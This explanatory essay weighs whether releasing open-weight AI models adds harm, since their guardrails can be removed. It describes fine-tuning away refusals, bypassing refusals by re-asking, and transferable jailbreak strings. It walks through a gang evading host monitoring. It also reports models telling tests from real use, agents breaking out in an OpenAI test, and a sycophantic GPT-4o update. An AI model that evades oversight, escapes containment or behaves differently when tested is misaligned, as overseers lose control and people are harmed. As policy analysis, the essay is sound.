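# Whether wider access to a capable AI model increases harm when its guardrails can be removed

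## What guardrails are and who can remove them

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model and run it on their own machines. A closed model stays on servers controlled by its developer or by a host the developer has licensed, and users can reach it only through a service. Developers of both kinds add guardrails, meaning any measure intended to stop people from using the model to do harm. Someone who has downloaded a model can remove most of these guardrails, and the developer can't see what happens to the copy or recall it.

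People disagree about how much harm follows from this, and a good deal of money depends on the answer. In October 2026, *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised an MIT Technology Review article on the two sides. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wants more caution. Anthropic had just argued in a report that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it.

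### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. When a user sends a request, software converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same weights produce both the model's abilities and its tendency to refuse some requests. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

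Developers set the weights by training. The model predicts text from an enormous collection, and after each batch a program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of chosen examples. It costs far less because the expensive training is already done. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a law firm can fine-tune one to draft documents. The procedure works the same way whatever the examples are for, so it can teach a model to stop refusing just as well.

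Many people call these models "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. The standard definition of open source also requires information about the training data, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included it. The distinction hardly matters for guardrails, because people can alter the weights without the original training data. A developer can also ban harmful uses in the licence, which gives an identifiable company a reason to comply but is no deterrent to a person planning a crime.

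### Three layers of guardrails

Some guardrails are inside the model, some are around it, and some apply when users sign up. This division is close to the one in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Some guardrails are refusals trained into the model itself. After the main training, the developer trains the model further on examples in which it turns down dangerous requests. The resulting refusals are part of the weights, so they are included when someone downloads the model. They may have gaps from the start. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the refusals of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, blocked some requests but allowed help with developing software exploits. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. *Open Technical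 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that further training on enough examples can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this laborious. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals.

Developers can add filters and monitoring around a model. A filter is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks those that look dangerous. Monitoring covers many requests, and may catch an account whose questions seem harmless individually but add up to an attack. Anthropic, for instance, automatically screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or of work on biological weapons, according to *Media Monitor*. These protections run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights, so people who download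 the model don't get them. Some developers publish a filter alongside the model, but users can leave it switched off. AISI still sees some value in publishing filters, because they prevent accidents, slow down unsophisticated users and give honest companies something to build into their products.

One guardrail is the developer's control over accounts, which includes identity checks, limits on use, bans, and the power to change or withdraw the model. The developer has no such control over a copy that someone has downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People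 were later downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a public library of models. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch.

Hugging Face can take a model off its site. Bengio and colleagues call removal a significant barrier to casual misuse, but motivated people can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

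### Degrees of access

Developers can give access to a model in more than two ways. The table adapts a scale from Bengio and colleagues and adds a row for trusted access.

| Degree of access | What the user can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chat service | Type requests into a website or app | All three layers |
| Programming interface | Send requests from the user's own software, in bulk | All three layers, though the customer's own users may be out of sight |
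| Fine-tuning service | Train a private version on the developer's servers | Filters, monitoring and accounts |
| Trusted access | Use dangerous abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else | Chiefly the accounts: who gets in, and on what terms |
| Open weights | Run, copy, alter and pass on the model | Nothing, once a copy is out |

Several experiments that Casper and colleagues review show that customers of closed models can also weaken refusals through fine-tuning services.

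Under trusted access, the developer lowers the guardrails in and around the model and instead restricts who can use it. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos is a version of its Claude Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organisations can use it. OpenAI likewise makes organisations register before they can use its models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

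A model can move down the table. GLM-5.3, for example, went from trusted access to open weights within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments. After two weeks of testing, Z.ai published the weights. Anyone with suitable machines could then run the model, vetted or not, and Z.ai could not reverse the release.

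A closed model also belongs in the last row if someone steals its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would get a more capable model than most publicly available ones.

### Who the downstream parties are

Everyone who runs, hosts or alters a model after its release is a downstream party, and they have little else in common.

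Hobbyists seldom run the models this dispute is about. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary home computer has. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with more than 100 billion weights account for 1% of all downloads ever made, and those with fewer than a billion for 83%, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Anyone with money can still run a large model, because cloud companies rent out suitable machines by the hour.

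Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that companies download models to save money, keep their data in-house and have more control, and that many neglect the risks that come with the model. Other companies buy access from a hosting service, a firm that runs open-weight models on its own hardware. Like the developer of a closed model, a host could filter requests, keep logs and ban customers, but it doesn't have to. A customer who dislikes a host's rules can also switch to another host or run the model on rented machines.

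Researchers need a model's weights for work that a chat window does not allow, such as examining how the model works internally. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in January 2025 let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the best of the day.

Criminals and states can use the same files. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines the spread of such models among malicious non-state groups. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies, which indicate that groups associated with states already use AI tools in cyber operations. Governments depend least on public releases because they have the means to train their own models or steal them.

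Several of these people often handle the same model. One person fine-tunes it, another compresses it, and a third posts the result in a different country, so it may be unclear who answers for the harm if the last user commits a crime. The chain can also reduce the skill that misuse takes. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the ability or the motive to remove safeguards. But Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards, and a person who downloads one of these does not need the ability to remove them.

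### Open-weight models in late 2026

The leading open-weight models are Chinese. The most capable at the start of December was probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, again from Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it through a programming interface on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. People's Daily reported that the weights were public by late November. American firms such as Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, July 2026) also publish weights, but their models have had less reach. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July, according to Xinhua.

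The best closed models remain some months ahead of the best open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Rankings change quickly, so any snapshot is slightly misleading. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September and open models held the next four. By mid-October closed models held all eight places, and ten days later Kimi K3.1 Pro was second.

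### What the dispute is about

People misuse closed models too. Attackers still get past these models' guardrails at a fairly high rate, according to Bengio and colleagues, and people committed fraud, hacking and forgery before AI existed. A crime committed with an open-weight model therefore does not by itself show that releasing the weights caused harm. The criminal might have done as well with a closed model, an open-weight model released earlier, or no model at all.

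The two sides disagree about marginal risk, which is the expected harm if a developer releases the weights minus the expected harm if it does not, given everything people can already get. Suppose a fraudster would otherwise have used a closed service, which would have banned him after a week. The release adds the harm he does from the second week on, minus the harm he would still have done by opening a new account. Harm that defenders prevent because they hold the weights is also subtracted, so marginal risk can be negative.

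How much harm releasing a model's weights adds depends on what the developer would do instead. It might sell the model through a chat service, limit it to vetted users or shelve it, and each option leaves a different amount of harm to subtract from the harm of release. The added harm also depends on the date. A release that would have given everyone a new ability in June may add very little in December if a rival has published an equally capable model by then.

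## The case that releasing the weights adds harm

People who think that releasing a capable model's weights adds harm generally rely on five premises:

1. The model can help someone do serious harm.
2. People can remove its guardrails cheaply.
3. Some people want to do that harm and lack the ability to do it without the model.
4. Nobody else sees what they do with a private copy, so nobody can warn the target, ban the user or repair the guardrail that failed.
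5. The developer cannot undo the release.

People who make this case conclude that release raises expected harm. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made all these points in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, when open-weight models were far weaker. They worried mainly about extreme harms, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

The answers to three empirical questions differ from one model to the next: what the model can do, how easily its guardrails can be removed, and who lacks the ability to do harm without it. Privacy and permanence mostly follow from the fact that people can run a downloaded file on their own machines and keep it. How much they matter is still an empirical question. A host's ability to monitor its users prevents harm only if the host uses it and acts on what it finds, and a permanent release does little damage if the model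 never turns out to be dangerous.

The conclusion also requires that defenders don't prevent more harm with the weights than attackers cause, which the five premises leave out.

### Ability, cost and motive

Much of the evidence that models have dangerous abilities comes from tests by their developers. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than showing they would. Open-weight models get similar scores on some of these tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons.

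Removing guardrails can take very little work. Seger and colleagues noted that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning is harder, and they thought it required roughly the knowledge taught in a graduate course in machine learning. But people who can't do it can download a copy that someone else has modified.

Some models' guardrails can be bypassed without altering the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

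The premise about motive best fits criminals who can run a model but could not have trained one, and who can't already do everything the model would do for them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, and that they would gain more from AI agents that help with many tasks. One person could then supervise several agents as they break into a network, keep their access and spread to other machines.

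A framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, somewhat undercuts this premise. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. These actors are also more likely to have skilled staff already. Seger and colleagues answered a similar objection in 2023. They estimated that Meta's Llama 2 had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could rent enough hardware to run it for $4 an hour. An attacker might also need only a few answers, for instance if one revealed a critical flaw in a power grid's software. Today's leading open-weight models are many times larger than Llama 2 and so cost more per hour to run, but an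 attacker might still need only a few answers.

Releasing one model's weights can also weaken the guardrails of other models. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used the weights of two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, to search for strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

### What a host could see during an attack

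Suppose a gang wants to break into a company's network and demand a ransom. To use a closed model through the developer's service, the gang first has to open an account. The developer can check who is applying and keep the model's most dangerous abilities for vetted customers. A gang that downloads the weights doesn't need an account, so it avoids both controls.

The gang may then want to fine-tune the model on examples of successful attacks. A host that offers fine-tuning can read the examples and refuse the job, as Seger and colleagues point out. If the gang fine-tunes the model on its own machines, nobody else reads the examples.

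Next, the gang asks the model how to exploit the software on the company's servers. A filter blocks some of these requests, so the gang rewords them and tries again. The failed attempts are a warning sign to the host, which may ban the account before the gang finds wording that works. If the gang runs a private copy of the model, it can try as often as it likes without being banned.

During the break-in, the model may work as an agent. It writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next one. When the model is hosted, every round passes through the host's servers, so the host may see the target's name as well as the commands. Bengio and colleagues list several possible responses by the host, including recording the activity, blocking the output and shutting the system down. The host could also warn the company while the attack is in progress. If the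 gang is using its own copy, the company has to notice the intruders by itself.

After the attack, the host still has its records. It can give them to the police, look for other accounts that behave similarly and adjust its filters to block the same trick. The records of a private copy stay on the gang's machines, and the developer may never learn that anyone used its model. Anthropic has published accounts of hacking campaigns that used its models, and Saxe cites them as examples of what criminals could do in private. Comparable accounts of downloaded models are harder to produce because no host is watching, so a shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that few have occurred.

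A host could do all of this, but a gang can use false identities, spread its requests over many accounts or divide an attack into tasks that each look innocent. How often hosts catch such users is a separate empirical question. An open-weight model is also not private if the gang uses it through a hosting service. Tse and colleagues also suggest indirect ways to learn about misuse, such as studying abuse of similar closed models and tracking the modified models that people publish, but they accept that these methods do not close the gap.

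### Irreversibility

When a developer corrects a flaw in an open-weight model, the old copies still have it, and Seger and colleagues explain why many users won't switch to the corrected version. An ordinary software update usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do. Users who want that ability, criminals most of all, have a reason to keep the old version.

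A model may become more dangerous after its release, even though its weights stay the same, because people can connect it to tools that weren't available when the developer tested it. Seger and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a program that let OpenAI's models pursue a goal over many steps when the models alone answered one prompt at a time. ChemCrow connected a language model to 17 chemistry tools. Tse and colleagues add that a model trained without hazardous information can still use that information if someone supplies it through a search tool. After release, the developer can restrict the model in response to such dangers only if it has kept the weights private.

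Testing may also miss abilities that already exist. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

A developer can't take back weights once it has published them. Waiting lets it decide later whether to release them, but delays whatever good the release would do. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, a developer should suspend a release if the model crosses certain red lines. If the developer discovers the danger only after release, the rest of society has to deal with it.

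The danger from a permanent release can shrink over time. A model that is good at finding flaws in today's software should be less useful to attackers once people have fixed those flaws. This is less reassuring for biology, where defences can take years to build. Permanence also helps honest users, because a provider cannot change or discontinue a model they have come to depend on. AISI counts this among the benefits of open-weight models.

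### The argument from rare disasters

Nearly everyone who downloads a model uses it for ordinary purposes. Release could still do more harm than good if it slightly raised the chance of an enormous disaster. Seger and colleagues cite a definition of extreme harm that starts at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The argument depends on how the expected harm added by release compares with the benefit. If *n* people want to cause a disaster that would do harm *D*, and release raises each one's chance of success by a small amount *p*, the expected added harm is roughly *n* × *p* × *D*. If *m* ordinary users each gain *b*, the benefit is *m* × *b*.

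Suppose ten million users each gain $100 from a release, for a total of $1 billion. Suppose also that ten other people want to cause a disaster that would cost $300 billion, and the release raises each one's chance of success by one in a thousand. That adds about a 1% chance of disaster, or an expected loss of $3 billion. The expected loss is three times the gain, even though the release probably won't lead to a disaster. Several years without one would therefore not show that the release had been a good decision.

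The result depends heavily on *p*. If the release raises each person's chance by only one in ten thousand, the expected loss falls to $300 million and the release is worth making. Nobody has measured *p* for a disaster that has never happened. Any estimate of *p* also has to count only the risk that the release adds.

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from repeated releases can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable compared with the one before.

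### Whether defenders gain as much

Publishing the code of ordinary software often helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues doubt that the same is true of capable AI models. They use a set of questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe:

- Would attackers and defenders have obtained the knowledge anyway?
- Can they put it to use?
- Will many more people help to find solutions?
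- Do good solutions exist?
- How hard is it to get everyone to adopt them?

Publishing software code tends to help defenders more than attackers. Attackers can often find a flaw without seeing the code, while a patch usually removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Fixing a model is harder because researchers poorly understand why it behaves as it does. Most fixes are therefore partial, and people running their own copies can ignore them. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and expect the balance between attackers and defenders to vary between models and uses.

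They reason mainly about flaws in the published model itself, and less about defenders who use a model to protect something else, such as a bank searching its own software for weaknesses. For such uses, the balance has to be worked out field by field. Dario Amodei did this for biology in a post for Anthropic in July 2026. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while building defences would take years even in the best case. He does not treat this as settled, and wants developers to test for it before release.

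### From a forecast to named models

In 2023 the case rested mostly on a forecast. Seger and colleagues thought existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. They recommended assuming that the next generation might be, and withholding the weights of some models "at least initially". In the meantime, developers could release models in stages or give researchers and auditors special access.

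The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) took a stricter line and argued that developers must not release a model if they cannot do so safely.

The case now rests partly on the time that closed weights give defenders. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models it had tested were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. During this lag, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without the guardrails. Anthropic tried this in the spring by giving selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according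 to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On this argument, keeping weights closed is worthwhile even if a rival will soon release similar ones.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar point in August, weeks after AI agents in an OpenAI test broke out and penetrated Hugging Face's systems. In *The Defender's Window*, he wrote that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3 but did not name it, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* noted. He advised companies to use AI to find and fix their weaknesses quickly, but did not ask the model's developer, Z.ai, to withhold the weights.

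At the end of September, after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that the model had significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious actors. They based this partly on simulated tests in which simple techniques bypassed its safeguards at least 64% of the time.

### Commercial interests and concessions

Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from closed models, which compete with free downloads. Some critics accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its business, a charge that Amodei rejects in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In its study of GLM-5.3, Anthropic finds its own safeguards much better than a competitor's. Brockman recommends OpenAI's products by name, although he says that competitors' tools would do as well.

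These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims, particularly their tests of rival models, but they do not explain the whole case. AISI is a government body, and most of the people who wrote the 2023 paper worked at universities and research institutes. The most telling support comes from Z.ai, which has a commercial reason to play down the risks. Tse and colleagues accept that people can strip an open-weight model's safeguards, that its developer can't see how they use it and that nobody can retract it. OpenAI's position is also mixed. Axios reports that the company signed an open letter in July urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, while Anthropic did not.

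Few of these people oppose open weights in general. According to The Decoder, Amodei says he has never advocated a ban and would prefer mandatory safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed. AISI uses open weights for some of its own safety research. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, and Brockman thinks AI may eventually favour them. Bengio and colleagues say that the benefits of release may outweigh the risks for models too weak to be dangerous. Seger and colleagues judge that openness had done substantially more good than harm for most software and AI up to 2023. They also expect that some models too risky to release at first could become safe to release later, once society has better defences.

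## The case for wide distribution

People who favour open weights argue either that releasing a model adds little harm, because attackers could do much the same without it, or that the benefits of release outweigh the added harm. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but someone who makes the second can accept all five premises of the case against release and still recommend release.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's July open letter, which OpenAI also signed, concedes "real and distinct risks" but argues that openness is worth them. Nvidia, another signatory, wrote that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). That is true, but releasing a model's weights could still increase those risks.

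More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, and many of them profit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and its head, Jensen Huang, said in July that "free AI should be great for chips" (Quartz, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, Hugging Face distributes models, and many smaller signatories build products on models they would otherwise have to pay more for. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI signed, since it sells closed models.

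Other advocates have less commercial interest in wide distribution. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union has written about open models as a question of political freedom. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who develops open training methods, writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, which also signed the letter.

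### What attackers already have

An attacker who can already cause a harm without a model gains little from its release. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is no more to blame for bioterrorism than the internet is, because information about biological weapons is already widely available online.

The same reasoning applies to software. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in June 2026 that, even without such a model, researchers could already find many of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos was finding. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws for years on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one for free.

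According to this argument, release adds little harm. It is most convincing when applied to skilled attackers, who can use existing tools, and less so when applied to criminals who need a model's help with many steps. The argument also weakens as open-weight models improve. If a new model is clearly better than everything already public, attackers' only equal substitutes are closed models, which have guardrails.

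When advocates argue that existing tools serve attackers almost as well as the new model, they weaken their own case that defenders urgently need it, because those tools probably serve defenders almost as well too. One way to resolve this is to show that attackers have substitutes that defenders lack. For example, a criminal may be willing to use a stolen account on a closed service, while a hospital is not.

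### Releases by other developers

A developer that believes its model is dangerous may still see little point in withholding it, because a rival will soon publish something similar. *Beyond the Binary* describes how one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

The record so far gives this argument some support. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026), Lambert counted 204 days between the release of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and that of GLM-5.2, the first open-weight model he found comparable as a general agent. This surprised him, because he had expected the lag to grow as American companies rapidly added computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread, that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost, and that rich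 companies and states can afford it anyway.

According to this argument, one developer's release adds little harm because others will release similar models anyway. Someone can accept this and still think everyone would be safer if no developer released such a model. If every developer reasons this way, each will judge its own release harmless, and they will all release their models.

If a rival will soon publish an equal model, releasing now adds less benefit as well as less harm. Suppose a publicly available model causes harm *h* and benefit *b* each month, and the rival will publish in *k* months. Releasing now adds roughly *h* × *k* of harm and *b* × *k* of benefit. A small *k* makes both amounts small but doesn't change which is larger. The rival's plans are therefore a reason to care less about the decision, but not by themselves a reason to release. Even a short delay matters, though,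 if most of the harm would come before defenders have repaired their software.

The length of the wait depends on how many developers can reach the frontier. In November 2025, the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted about 20 labs in the United States that released high-quality open models, and a similar number in China. But many of the American labs released smaller models under more restrictive licences. Lambert wrote in June 2026 that two companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, had come to dominate the top of the field by reputation. If only two or three developers are able to train a leading model and willing to publish it, one of them could delay the ability's spread by months by holding back.

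That group could shrink further. Pukar Hamal, head of the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed to compete at the frontier. But the open-weight models released since then have not yet fallen far behind.

### Defenders who need their own copy

Security teams have several reasons to want a model on their own machines. Their work may involve unpublished code, passwords and records of a break-in, which they may be unwilling or forbidden to send to another company. They may need to adapt the model to unusual systems. They also need to keep access during an attack, even if a provider's service goes down or its filter blocks them. Nvidia, as quoted by Axios, argues that defenders who can't run AI on their own infrastructure are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

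Refusals are a particular problem for defenders. A request to find a weakness in software looks much the same whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers train models to refuse these requests, defenders lose a useful tool, while motivated attackers can train their own models.

Advocates who make this argument accept that attackers gain something from release. They hold that defenders gain more, which would make marginal risk negative.

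One alternative to wide distribution is trusted access for vetted defenders. Nvidia, in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, argues that defenders need both closed and open frontier models so they can choose the right one for each job. Trusted access also tends to reach large organisations first. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have weak defences. They call existing programmes that help defenders important but insufficient.

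Publishing the weights does not necessarily help these organisations either. A school that has no security staff and can't keep up with ordinary software updates is unlikely to set up a model that needs more than a terabyte of memory. It is more likely to benefit if a security company uses the model on its behalf, and that company could also apply for trusted access. The case for open weights is stronger for organisations that have capable staff but would wait a long time for approval or are based in a country where the developer does not offer trusted access.

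Ordinary users also value the privacy of running a model on their own hardware. A law firm may not want a provider to read its clients' documents, and a dissident may not want anyone to keep a record of her questions. Stanley (2025) names the practicality of running models locally as one of three developments that will determine whether language models become a centralised, authoritarian technology or a more democratic one. An advocate of wide distribution can hardly deny that this privacy adds harm, because it also conceals criminals' requests. The advocate has to argue that the benefits of private use outweigh that harm, as many people believe they do for encrypted messages.

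### Research by outsiders

Researchers who hold a model's weights can study its internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same version. The Microsoft letter argues that a broad community can find weaknesses and develop safeguards that a single company would miss, and that closed models may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Huang likewise says that openness makes AI more secure because other people can look for weaknesses and fix them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI*.

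Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees will have the deep access that some safety research requires. Those companies would control much of the evidence about whether their own products are safe.

The research that wide access allows is a benefit to weigh against the harm of release. It may also reduce harm later, because discoveries about one model can improve the safeguards of others, though not of copies already downloaded.

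Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on open-sourcing, later told the Carnegie Council in an interview that someone who wants to misuse a model mostly needs its weights, while many of the benefits of openness require much more, including the training code and an account of how the developer made its decisions. A developer that publishes only the weights therefore enables most of the harm but only part of the research. As in 2023, she suggested giving researchers special access instead, this time through interfaces for studying and fine-tuning a model.

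Such interfaces would meet many researchers' needs, but the developer would decide who gets access and what they may do with it. It could turn away its critics or change the terms halfway through a project. Lambert mentions the resentment Anthropic caused in June 2026 with what he calls silent safeguards on AI researchers. An independent body could grant access instead. Much research does not need the newest model and can use older or weaker open-weight models at less risk.

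### Concentrated power

If developers keep the best models closed, a few companies decide who can use them, for what and at what price. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to this even when the companies decide well. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he wrote that the problem with a decision Anthropic had since reversed was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". An essay from the think tank Chatham House calls concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI that only wider access can reduce.

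Governments can also cut off access to a model that people can use only through its developer. According to Lambert, a US export restriction effectively banned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Such an order cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a serious attempt to contain AI would require governments to license models, restrict what researchers publish and take further powers as each measure failed. They compare this with American efforts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. The government eventually abandoned those restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

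Concentration also creates a technical risk, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a model can exploit all the products that rely on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Huang said that "one single point of attack, one single source of failure" would leave the world more vulnerable. Closed developers can also cause harm by accident, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face break-in.

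Advocates of wide distribution generally accept that release adds some misuse, but they weigh it against the abuse or mishandling of concentrated power. There is no common unit for comparing the two harms, and people who trust governments and large companies will reasonably weigh them differently from people who don't.

Seger now stresses the case for wide distribution more than she used to. In the Carnegie Council interview she described "a massive control problem on both sides", because closed models leave control with a few companies and open ones may give it to people who would misuse it. The best argument she had heard for corporate control was that three or four companies are easier to regulate, but she was not sure she accepted it. Demos, the British think tank where she directs digital policy, published a report in 2025 on the strategic use of openness in AI. Mozilla (2025) welcomed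 the report and warned against letting power over AI concentrate as power over the internet had.

But publishing weights may not spread power very far. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* examines AI models and the data, labour, software and computing power behind them, and concludes that openness alone does not make power less concentrated. A company that downloads a leading model still needs expensive machines to run it. Europe has only 5–6% of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 75%, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*. Wide use of the largest open-weight models could therefore enrich the owners of chips and data centres, several of whom signed the July letter.

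The same paper warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open-weight models uncritically only exchange one dependency for another. The new dependency is milder in that the developer can't switch off a downloaded copy, but users still rely on the developer for the next version. Tech Policy Press' *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from Big Tech?* considers open-source AI's effect on large companies more uncertain than either side admits.

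Governments can also limit the power of AI companies directly. Seger suggests that strict safety tests for the largest models would restrain the biggest developers and give smaller ones room to catch up. This would work only if regulators were willing to stand up to those companies.

### American policy

The US government officially endorsed open-weight models in July 2025, when the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) included a section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The plan calls for "leading open models founded on American values" (FedScoop, 2025) because, it argues, open models could become global standards in business and academic research. Their makers would then gain influence, which the plan calls "geostrategic value". The plan also recommends that federal agencies work with academics to increase the development, adoption and evaluation of AI, according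 to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, wrote in VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* that the White House had turned open-source AI from a technical topic into an urgent national concern. But some administration officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

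The argument about influence is that the benefits outweigh the harm, and those benefits go to whichever country makes the most popular models. A year later the leading ones were Chinese. By the time of the July letter, Washington was debating whether to restrict models such as Kimi K3, according to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A week earlier, China's president, Xi Jinping, had called for openness and global cooperation in AI. An American official concerned about influence can consistently support American open-weight models and oppose Chinese ones. But influence has little bearing on misuse, since a criminal can download either.

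### Stopping harm at its targets

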